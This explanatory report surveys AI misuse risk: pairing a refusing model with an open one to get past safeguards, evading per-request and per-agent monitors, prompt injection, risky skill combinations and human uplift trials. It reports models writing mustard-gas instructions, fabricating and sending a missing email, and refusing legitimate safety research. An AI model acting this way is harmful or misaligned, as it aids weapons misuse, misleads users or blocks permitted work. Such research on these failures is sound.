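| Weaker model | Its better result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

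Llama 2 70B and its partner model reached 43% together, though neither exceeded about 3% alone. The two smaller Llama models gained much less, presumably because they couldn't reliably do even their own share, and a stronger partner couldn't make up for that.

Mistral and Mixtral each succeeded about a quarter of the time unaided. Pairing them with a model that refuses harmful requests doubled Mistral's rate but added only six percentage points to Mixtral's, which could be chance if the two measurements are independent. With the weakest version of Claude as its partner, Mixtral did slightly worse than it had alone. A model's unaided success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much such a partner will help.

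The test cases are artificial. Claude 3 Opus wrote them, which may have favoured it as one of the combined models, and each one specified the flaw in advance. The grading may also be unreliable. Hiring security experts to check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. In a separate experiment that supports their argument, they asked image generators for nude scenes and labelled the results by hand, without knowing which set-up had produced each image. In one of three sets of 100 requests, neither generator succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but the combination succeeded 30% of the time.

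In another experiment, a weaker model generated the requests to the guarded model, with no person planning the work. On 130 hacking tasks, help from Opus, the guarded model, raised Mixtral's success rate from 11% to 22%, but Mistral's only from 2% to 5%. A user therefore doesn't have to know how to combine the pieces, though in 2024 the gains without a human planner were modest.

None of the experiments measured how much combining models helps people do harm. A competent programmer can put a flaw into his own code, so combining models would mainly save him time and let him make more attempts. The researchers made only limited attempts at jailbreaking, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better than the combination on some tasks. The risk from combining models would remain even if developers made jailbreaks impossible.

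### As open-weight models improve

The open-weight models in that experiment were far weaker than those now available. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared recent open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. During most of 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

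Other measurements don't show the lag shrinking steadily. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It puts the lag in cyber ability alone at six to seven months in October 2026. The methods differ, but every recent figure lies between three and seven months.

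A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, with two closed models released after the ones GLM-5.2 had matched. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2. The Decoder, a news site, reports that in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations.

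For any fixed task, better open models should eventually reduce what a guarded model contributes. Suppose an open model succeeds 5% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help from a guarded model. A year later, a new open model succeeds 40% of the time alone and 50% with the same help. The guarded model's contribution has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10, but the attacker's overall chance of success has risen from 45% to 50%. The guarded model's provider could truthfully report that its marginal risk was falling, but only because open models had become more dangerous on their own.

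A new closed model may be able to do harmless but difficult work that no open model can yet do, and for some months it could contribute a great deal to harm. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the ability of both models, though not in every pair. A guarded model's contribution may also last. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training an open model on harmless-looking output from a guarded one can raise the open model's harmful abilities, after which the user no longer needs the guarded model.

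A model can be hard to use even after someone has downloaded its parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated users remain a concern. These barriers look fairly low in cyber work. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's testers, and a long test run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against roughly $85 with the closed models it matched. People who rent a hosted copy don't need their own hardware, but the host may notice what they are doing.

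### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude more broadly that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which it is used. For example, a phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or file, but the email itself is ordinary. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails.

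They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They still want models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

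That correction weakens the broad version of their claim. Even when a model can't distinguish good uses from bad, a developer can decide that preventing the bad ones justifies refusing both. Cullen (2024) replies similarly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements either way don't help. A developer might have a model refuse all requests for nude images but still write ordinary emails, and can make the same judgment about narrower kinds of help.

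Developers can also test whether models can be combined to cause harm. Jones and colleagues want them to keep testing for as long as a model is in use, since every new release creates new pairs. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, but a developer could start with the most capable open-weight models, stripped of their safeguards. OpenAI did related work before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks. The altered model improved, especially in biology, but on average still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. The researchers concluded that the release might add some new biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier.

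Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will search hard for misuse they can't fix, because if they found it, they would have to admit to releasing a model that attackers could use. They would rather have third parties build and test the strongest attack methods to give defenders early warning.

Providers of closed models can watch how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that judging an account after hundreds of requests will be easier than judging each request alone, and researchers have begun to benchmark account-level monitoring. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* explains that monitoring becomes harder when the pieces of a harmful task pass through different agents, because no single monitor sees them all. When one agent handles every piece, its monitor has the evidence but must still work out what the pieces make. In the pairings that Jones and colleagues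 tested, the guarded model's provider would have seen only the harmless requests, and the rest of the work could have run on the user's own computer.

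## What changes when a model works inside software?

When a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, the user has to paste it in, check whether it works and ask about any errors. An agent working in the spreadsheet does these steps itself. Given a goal, it chooses an action, such as a click, typing or a command. The software carries out the action, and the result, such as a screenshot or an error message, becomes part of the model's next input. This repeats until the model treats the job as finished or someone stops it.

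Some agents operate a graphical interface, using its windows, menus and buttons. Others type commands at a command line or edit a programmer's files. In each setting the user gets finished work instead of advice, and the agent can move the output of one program into another, for example from a spreadsheet into an email.

Seeing the results of its actions helps a model most in long tasks, where retrying failed steps can greatly improve the odds of finishing. An agent receives error messages directly, while a chatbot can help with a retry only if its user recognises the failure and describes it accurately.

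Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report of test results published with the model in May, describes a test in which models ran political manipulation campaigns on imitation social media and faced obstacles such as suspended accounts. The testers used versions of the models with less training to refuse, so that they could measure ability rather than willingness. They ran each of two scenarios nine times and scored each run against 70 criteria. Opus 4.8 met 73% of the criteria in one scenario and 55% in the other, compared with 57% and 47% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its posts were hardly better than Opus 4.7's. The improvement came mainly from recovering after errors and persisting past obstacles, so a test of the writing alone would have missed it. Anthropic still judged that the model needed substantial human direction for many of the steps, and the fully trained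 versions refused the work almost immediately.

### How a purpose drops out of view

Suppose an office manager is planning a surprise retirement party for a colleague, Maria. The manager asks an agent to find an afternoon when Maria has no meetings, list everyone who has worked on Maria's projects, add up a column of contributions and message everyone on the list except Maria. The opening request may mention the party. The agent then opens a calendar, filters some rows, adds up the column and deletes a name from a mailing list. Someone who saw only those actions couldn't tell whether they were for a party or a disciplinary hearing.

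A question in a chat usually reveals something about what the person wants. Inside software, the model mostly processes file names, cell references and error messages. The user may have explained the purpose hundreds of actions earlier, or never explained it because the files were already there. The model can also tell what to do next from the work itself, since a broken formula needs the same repair whatever the spreadsheet is for.

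A model working inside software may help with something harmful because it has too little information to recognise the purpose, as a human clerk might. It may also have that information on the screen and continue anyway, because the training that makes it refuse in conversation hasn't carried over to this kind of work. More context would help only in the first case.

### The findings on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

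The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. Anthropic's main audit of the model's behaviour consisted of about 2,400 investigations. In these, an auditor model, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training, played the user and made up the responses of any tools. In a small pilot outside the scored audit, the auditor could give the model under test an isolated computer desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and could put files on it beforehand.

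The pilot turned up kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one of two cases Anthropic describes, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. In the other, it worked on the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a gang engaged in heinous crimes. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment, so the weakness was probably not new. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pilot included or what share ended in misuse.

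Anthropic's explanation is that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical user interfaces). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* states that the training fails there. That is too strong, because both models refused about 88% of harmful tasks in a separate, larger test of computer use.

Another result in the same system card supports Anthropic's more cautious version. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 office tasks they had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that wasn't in the inbox. The model sometimes made up the email and sent it. Instructions to show more restraint reduced such overreach in coding work but not in graphical interfaces. This behaviour doesn't involve criminal users, but it is another case of a method of control working less well on a desktop than elsewhere.

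The problem may extend beyond graphical interfaces. In text, Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions on making controlled drugs, but it occasionally answered equivalent requests phrased in more technical or academic terms. If a model's refusals depend on how a request looks, they will be less reliable wherever requests look unfamiliar, such as in a half-filled spreadsheet.

The explanation that the purpose was hidden doesn't fit the gang's accounts, because the purpose was strongly implied. In its summary, Anthropic describes both models as "knowingly supporting—in small ways" efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. "In small ways" seems an odd description of detailed instructions for making a weapon, though it may fairly describe how useful the help was in practice. The pilot didn't measure that usefulness, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the instructions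 were correct, how they compared with what a web search finds, or whether anyone could have followed them.

A bookkeeper or an ordinary spreadsheet template could have produced the accounts instead, so the uplift may have been slight there as well. But a working ledger is useful immediately, while someone with written instructions for a chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. The ledger could therefore have contributed more to an actual crime, even though it is less alarming.

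The pilot is also poor evidence of how often such misuse would happen in practice. The auditor could rewind a conversation, try another approach and insert text as though the model had written it, which gave it more ways to get harmful output than most users have. On the other hand, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use, and thinks this may have made the model modestly less likely to cooperate with misuse in the main audit.

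Anthropic repeated the finding in a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, and it became the headline of Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The report was about the risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Neither organisation was estimating how much the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

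### Later models

Anthropic also runs a fixed test of 112 harmful computer tasks, which cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse such as posting fake customer reviews. Each model attempts every task twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. The test doesn't cover chemical weapons, so its results can't be used to check what the pilot found.

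| Model | Published | Refusal rate | Attempts not refused, out of about 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 88.4% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 88.3% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 84.8% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 89.3% | 24 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 93.8% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 81.7% | 41 |

The May results all come from one set of tasks, which may differ from February's. Opus 4.8 did clearly worse than Opus 4.7 on that set, though with only 112 tasks some of the difference could be chance. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to Opus 4.8 more readily starting a task without examining whether the intent was harmful. For instance, it was more likely to treat collecting public data as a straightforward technical job. This is the same problem as in the example of Maria's party, because collecting someone's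 public posts takes the same actions whether the user is a market researcher or a stalker.

Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.8, refused the most. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to bring weaker refusals.

Anthropic followed the February pilot by adding sessions on isolated computers to its main audit, beginning with Mythos Preview. Some sessions used a graphical desktop and others used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For Opus 4.8, two investigator models each worked through about 1,300 scenarios. Anthropic found Opus 4.8's susceptibility to misuse very low compared with earlier models of its kind. But it also reports that the model occasionally complied with extreme requests without elaborate jailbreaks, and that it took part "in substantial ways" in simulated users' efforts to develop biological and other weapons. Anthropic relies on safeguards outside the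 model to catch such cases, and doesn't report them separately for each setting.

The audit includes a separate score for graphical interfaces, but that score combines help for malicious users with harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. It is also an average. Anthropic had explained in February that, with averages, a model that gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

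Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results comparable to or better than those of Opus 4.8 across the agent tests. Opus 5 also cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the audit. These results show an overall improvement, but they don't show whether the gap between text and software has narrowed.

Researchers would have to give a model the same harmful goals in text and in computer tasks to measure the gap between the two settings. The available figures compare different goals. Opus 4.8, for example, responded harmlessly to all 300 harmful requests about elections in text, but refused only 82% of the computer tasks. Some of that 18-point difference may come from the setting and some from the choice of requests, since a request to suppress votes is easier to recognise as harmful than a request to collect public data.

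### Instructions from outsiders

An agent also reads material that its user didn't write, such as web pages, emails and shared files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that material, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it. The attacker then gets someone else's agent to carry out a step of his plan, and the provider's records link that step to an innocent customer.

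Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop against an automated attacker. When the model used extended reasoning and had no added safeguards, single attempts succeeded 18% of the time. Given 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker succeeded at least once for 79% of the goals. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would have succeeded for almost every goal, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Added safeguards reduced the single-attempt rate to 10% and the 200-attempt rate to 57%. In coding environments, a similar attacker never succeeded.

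The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had strengthened the attacker for the desktop test. They also expect lower success rates in real use, where tasks are more complicated and attackers have fewer advantages. By July, Anthropic was reporting that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 had improved most at resisting prompt injection.

### When safe components combine

Users can also download skills that other people have written and add them to their agents. A skill is a reusable package of procedures that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. A reviewer can inspect each skill for malicious content before anyone installs it.

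*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) defines skill composition risk as the risk that skills which pass separate checks will cause unsafe changes when an agent uses them together in a shared context. Its example combines three ordinary administrative tools: a skill that audits files, one that reviews security and one that manages access. The output of one can provide the target for another, and the combination can then expose sensitive files. The paper calls this route capability flow. Inspecting any one skill more closely wouldn't reveal the danger, because it comes from how the skills connect.

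This resembles the argument about filters that check one output at a time, except that here the user may have no harmful purpose. They may have installed three useful tools and given the agent a vague instruction.

In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to count the risky combinations. They examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry of user-contributed skills. The 651 skills that passed individual inspection form 211,575 possible pairs, and an automated scanner flagged risky patterns in 22% of them. The researchers had designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, so they expected many false alarms and had people check a sample of the flagged pairs. Only about one in five of those checked was a real risk.

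That leaves about 14,000 genuine hits. A pair can match more than one pattern, so at most 7% of the pairs are risky. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a user who chose ten at random from those that passed inspection could have up to three risky pairs on average. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who installs several file-management tools may be more likely than average to have skills that can act on one another's output.

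A risky pair of skills doesn't cause harm by itself. When the researchers kept a request the same and varied only the installed skills, the model complied most often with no skills installed. Adding skills extended what the agent could do but didn't make the model more willing to do harm. The researchers recommend inspecting each skill separately, checking combinations when a user installs a skill, and isolating skills' capabilities from one another.

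### The cost of stricter refusals

Training models to refuse more often could also block ordinary work. Security staff test websites for weaknesses every day, and office workers collect public data, merge lists and send bulk emails. A model that treated all such work as suspect would be of little use to either group.

Some evidence supports the objection. AISI told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were refusing some of its requests for help with research. Anthropic then built a set of reasonable coding requests from AI safety research and found that its 4.5 models refused about 60% of them. Wording seemed to trigger many of the refusals. For example, a long explanation of why the work was legitimate sounded like a jailbreak attempt. In one case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing.

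In these mistakes, as in the spreadsheet failures, the model's response seems to have depended too much on how the request looked and too little on what the work was for. Making such a model stricter would block more researchers who use alarming words, but it might not stop a criminal whose request looks like bookkeeping.

Better judgement can reduce both kinds of error, and there are signs that it has. Opus 4.6 refused only 14% of the safety research requests, while its refusal rate for harmful computer tasks stayed level with that of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's May test of Claude Code used 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate or dual-use ones. Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the malicious requests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.7, and both models completed 92% of the others.

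The computer-use test has no matching set of legitimate tasks, so Mythos Preview's 94% refusal rate may reflect better judgement, or the model may also be refusing more ordinary office work. Even a small rate of wrongful refusals matters because there are so many honest users. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious. A stricter model refuses 94% of malicious requests instead of 82%, but also wrongly refuses one more legitimate request in every hundred. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 12 more malicious ones and block 999 more legitimate ones. That might be justified to prevent help with a weapon, but hardly to prevent fake reviews.

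A developer can also set different rules for tasks that look alike but have different typical users. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 let the model look for security flaws in source code, which helps the people who maintain a program, but block the same search in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers.

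## Do people given a model get further than people without one?

Tests of refusals can't measure uplift, so researchers use human uplift trials, which copy the design of drug trials.

### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets a language model and the internet, and the other, the baseline, gets the internet without AI tools. Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill or motivation only by chance. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders who don't know who had the model mark the results. Careful teams also pre-register the trial, meaning they record the main measure in advance so that they can't later pick whichever one looks best.

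Every trial also needs a time limit, and the choice of limit can change the result. Suppose someone would need 41 sessions to finish a project alone and 37 with a model. If the trial stops after 39 sessions, they finish only with the model. If it stops after 50, they finish either way, so completion rates show no uplift even though the model saved four sessions.

Researchers must also choose whether to score completion of the whole task or the number of steps each person completes. Completion is closest to the harm that people worry about, but hardly anyone completes a hard task. Counting steps uses information from everyone, including those who fail. But if the last step is the bottleneck, a group can get further on average without any more people finishing the task.

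### How many people a trial needs

Two groups will rarely have identical success rates even if the model makes no difference, so a trial has to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from luck. Its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is its statistical power. For 80% power, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

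where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people.

Suppose a model multiplies the success rate by 1.4. If half of the people would succeed without the model, the rate rises from 50% to 70%, and a trial needs about 90 people per group to detect the difference. If only 6% would succeed without it, the rate rises to 8.4%, and the trial needs about 1,800 per group. A trial of ordinary size can therefore detect moderate help with a step that many people pass, but it will probably miss the same proportional gain in the number of people who complete a long chain of steps. When a low-powered trial finds no significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't help.

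### More steps in hacking tasks

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, scores the individual steps of cyberattacks. Script kiddies are low-skilled, opportunistic attackers, who may gain a lot from a model that writes code for them. The researchers devised eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically try, covering five of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack tactics and techniques. They divided each task into steps, which experts confirmed were feasible. When the researchers asked ten models for help with one step at a time, the models rarely refused, even those that had recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation.

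In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and others with only the internet. Attempts with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71 steps, which excludes zero but is compatible with anything from a trivial gain to nearly two steps.

A second analysis treated each of the eight tasks as one result. It estimated the chance that a randomly chosen attempt with code would beat a randomly chosen attempt without it, so 0.5 means no effect. The estimate was 0.59, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.72, which is not statistically significant. The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The first analysis supports a gain on these tasks. It is less certain that the gain would extend to other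 hacking tasks, because eight tasks are a small sample of what attackers do.

Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. This fits evidence from ordinary work that novices benefit most from AI, but some of the gain could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

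Suppose lasting skill and one-off luck contribute equally to the differences in people's scores. People who finish two steps below average on one task will average one step below on the next, because bad luck doesn't usually repeat, and people who finish two steps above will average one step above. The gap between the two groups halves from four steps to two without either group getting help. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without code, a good part of the 47% could have come from this effect. A comparison group that worked without code both times would show how much. Top performers may also have had little room to improve, if they were already finishing most of the steps.

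### Completing a laboratory workflow

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of physical work so far. In summer 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They were given a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

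The 77 people in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76, and only four of them later reported using any.

The pre-registered main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

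The individual tasks looked more favourable to the models.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (additional) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was significant among all participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. But that analysis excludes people who left early, and having a model may have influenced who stayed.

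Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have to pass each step to reach the next, so a group in which more people get started will tend to lead at every later step too. The statistical analysis of progress, which accounts for this, put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

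### Whether the gains compound

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because they chose it after the trial.

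If 1.42 were exactly right and applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. Cubing the ends of the interval gives 0.4 and 18. The pooled analysis also directly estimated the effect for the three core tasks together at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That makes a large effect unlikely, but it is compatible with no effect and with modest compounding, since a 10% gain at each of three tasks would multiply the completion rate by 1.33.

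The trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing a result that depends on about 6% of 76 people.

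The results also suggest that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the virus production rates already include that task. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, 2.8% of the model group and 2.2% of the internet group would have completed both. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with a few capable or persistent people accounting for most of the completions. Gains compound less in such a group than the simple product rule implies.

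Participants also didn't carry the product of one task into the next. For virus production, the researchers supplied the DNA constructs, so the trial couldn't measure how much it helps to prevent hidden flaws that would spoil later work. The trial didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, where a novice might fail with or without a model.

### Why the models didn't help more

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the model more did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to learn from text. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

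This seems to support the view that tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice, was the main obstacle. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans point to a different one in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on how participants chose the right DNA pieces and a suitable way to join them, a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer.

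Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded at the whole task. The success rate at the bench is therefore about 21% if all 56 people are counted, but as high as 41% if only the 29 are.

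Much of the failure therefore came before any work at the bench. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners have trouble spotting such answers. The internet group did at least as well at cloning as the model group, which fits the idea that bad advice offset some of the benefit of good advice.

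Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable for the computer-based part of the task, but better answers from a model don't prove that more people would finish the whole task. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The people who chose wrongly may also have been less able at the bench, which would lower that number.

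METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. They could underestimate them because participants may be slow to learn to use a model well. In this trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might help a model identify what went wrong. Outside a trial, a motivated person could spend months learning, and other companies could build easier tools on top of the models. But the trial also removed obstacles by giving people a working laboratory and four hours of training in using language models.

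### Answering questions on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much larger gains with some of the same models. In it, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a lab. Some problems were multiple-choice questions and others involved writing code. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

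Accuracy rose from about 5% among people with only the internet to just over 17% among people with models, a large increase by a factor of about 3.5. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of being right, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts without AI scored 22%.

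But language models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. So part of the uplift came from people passing on a model's answers, often imperfectly.

This helps explain why the result differs from the laboratory trial. A model can produce a correct answer to a written question by itself, but it can't produce a flask of healthy cells. Most questions were also single problems rather than a series of steps in which one failure ruins everything. Novices in the laboratory could learn from a failed attempt and try again, with or without a model, whereas most of the computer tasks gave no such feedback. The choice of models can't explain much of the difference, because both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

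*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them the most rigorous empirical tests of this risk so far. The computer study had a looser design, however. Its ten participants from outside science and engineering alternated between working with and without models, and they chose each task from a list, within limits set by a priority rule. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Many answers from ten people provide less information than the same number of answers from different people, because one person's results tend to be similar.

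*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, makes three further criticisms. People with models still usually got the answer wrong, with an accuracy of 17%. The generous time allowance may explain why this study found so much more uplift than earlier ones. The post also argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to show much about weapons.

The data give some support to the point about time. On most of the tests, people with models improved as they went on, while people without them hardly improved, so a shorter limit would probably have produced a smaller gap. But someone planning a serious crime has more than 13 hours, so the longer limit is more realistic.

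The point about harmless tasks is only partly right, because the virology and pathogen tests cover knowledge that worries biosecurity specialists. But Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that safeguards barely hindered misuse. That percentage is unsurprising if most of the questions were unlikely to set off a safeguard. The post argues that only one task, a long virology design problem, was clearly sensitive. On that task people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, a difference too small to mean anything. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this task is among the least informative in the study, even though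 it is the most relevant.

### Grading written plans

Most earlier trials had people write attack plans, which experts then graded. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises those trials. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some with only the internet. Their grades didn't differ significantly. If the models had no effect, there would be a 64% chance of a difference at least this large (p = 0.64). An OpenAI trial the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant gain from Claude 3.

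In 2025, Anthropic reported that plans by people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those of a control group, and plans by people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only eight to ten people, and Gupta and colleagues list no interval for either ratio. The change from no gain with 2023 models to a large gain in 2025 may not be due only to better models, because the tasks and the grading also changed.

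Gupta and colleagues' own study, from July 2026, was far larger. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to test a model before its release. Each person wrote an attack plan for an assigned scenario in one of the four weapons domains. Specialists graded every stage of the plans without knowing who had used the model.

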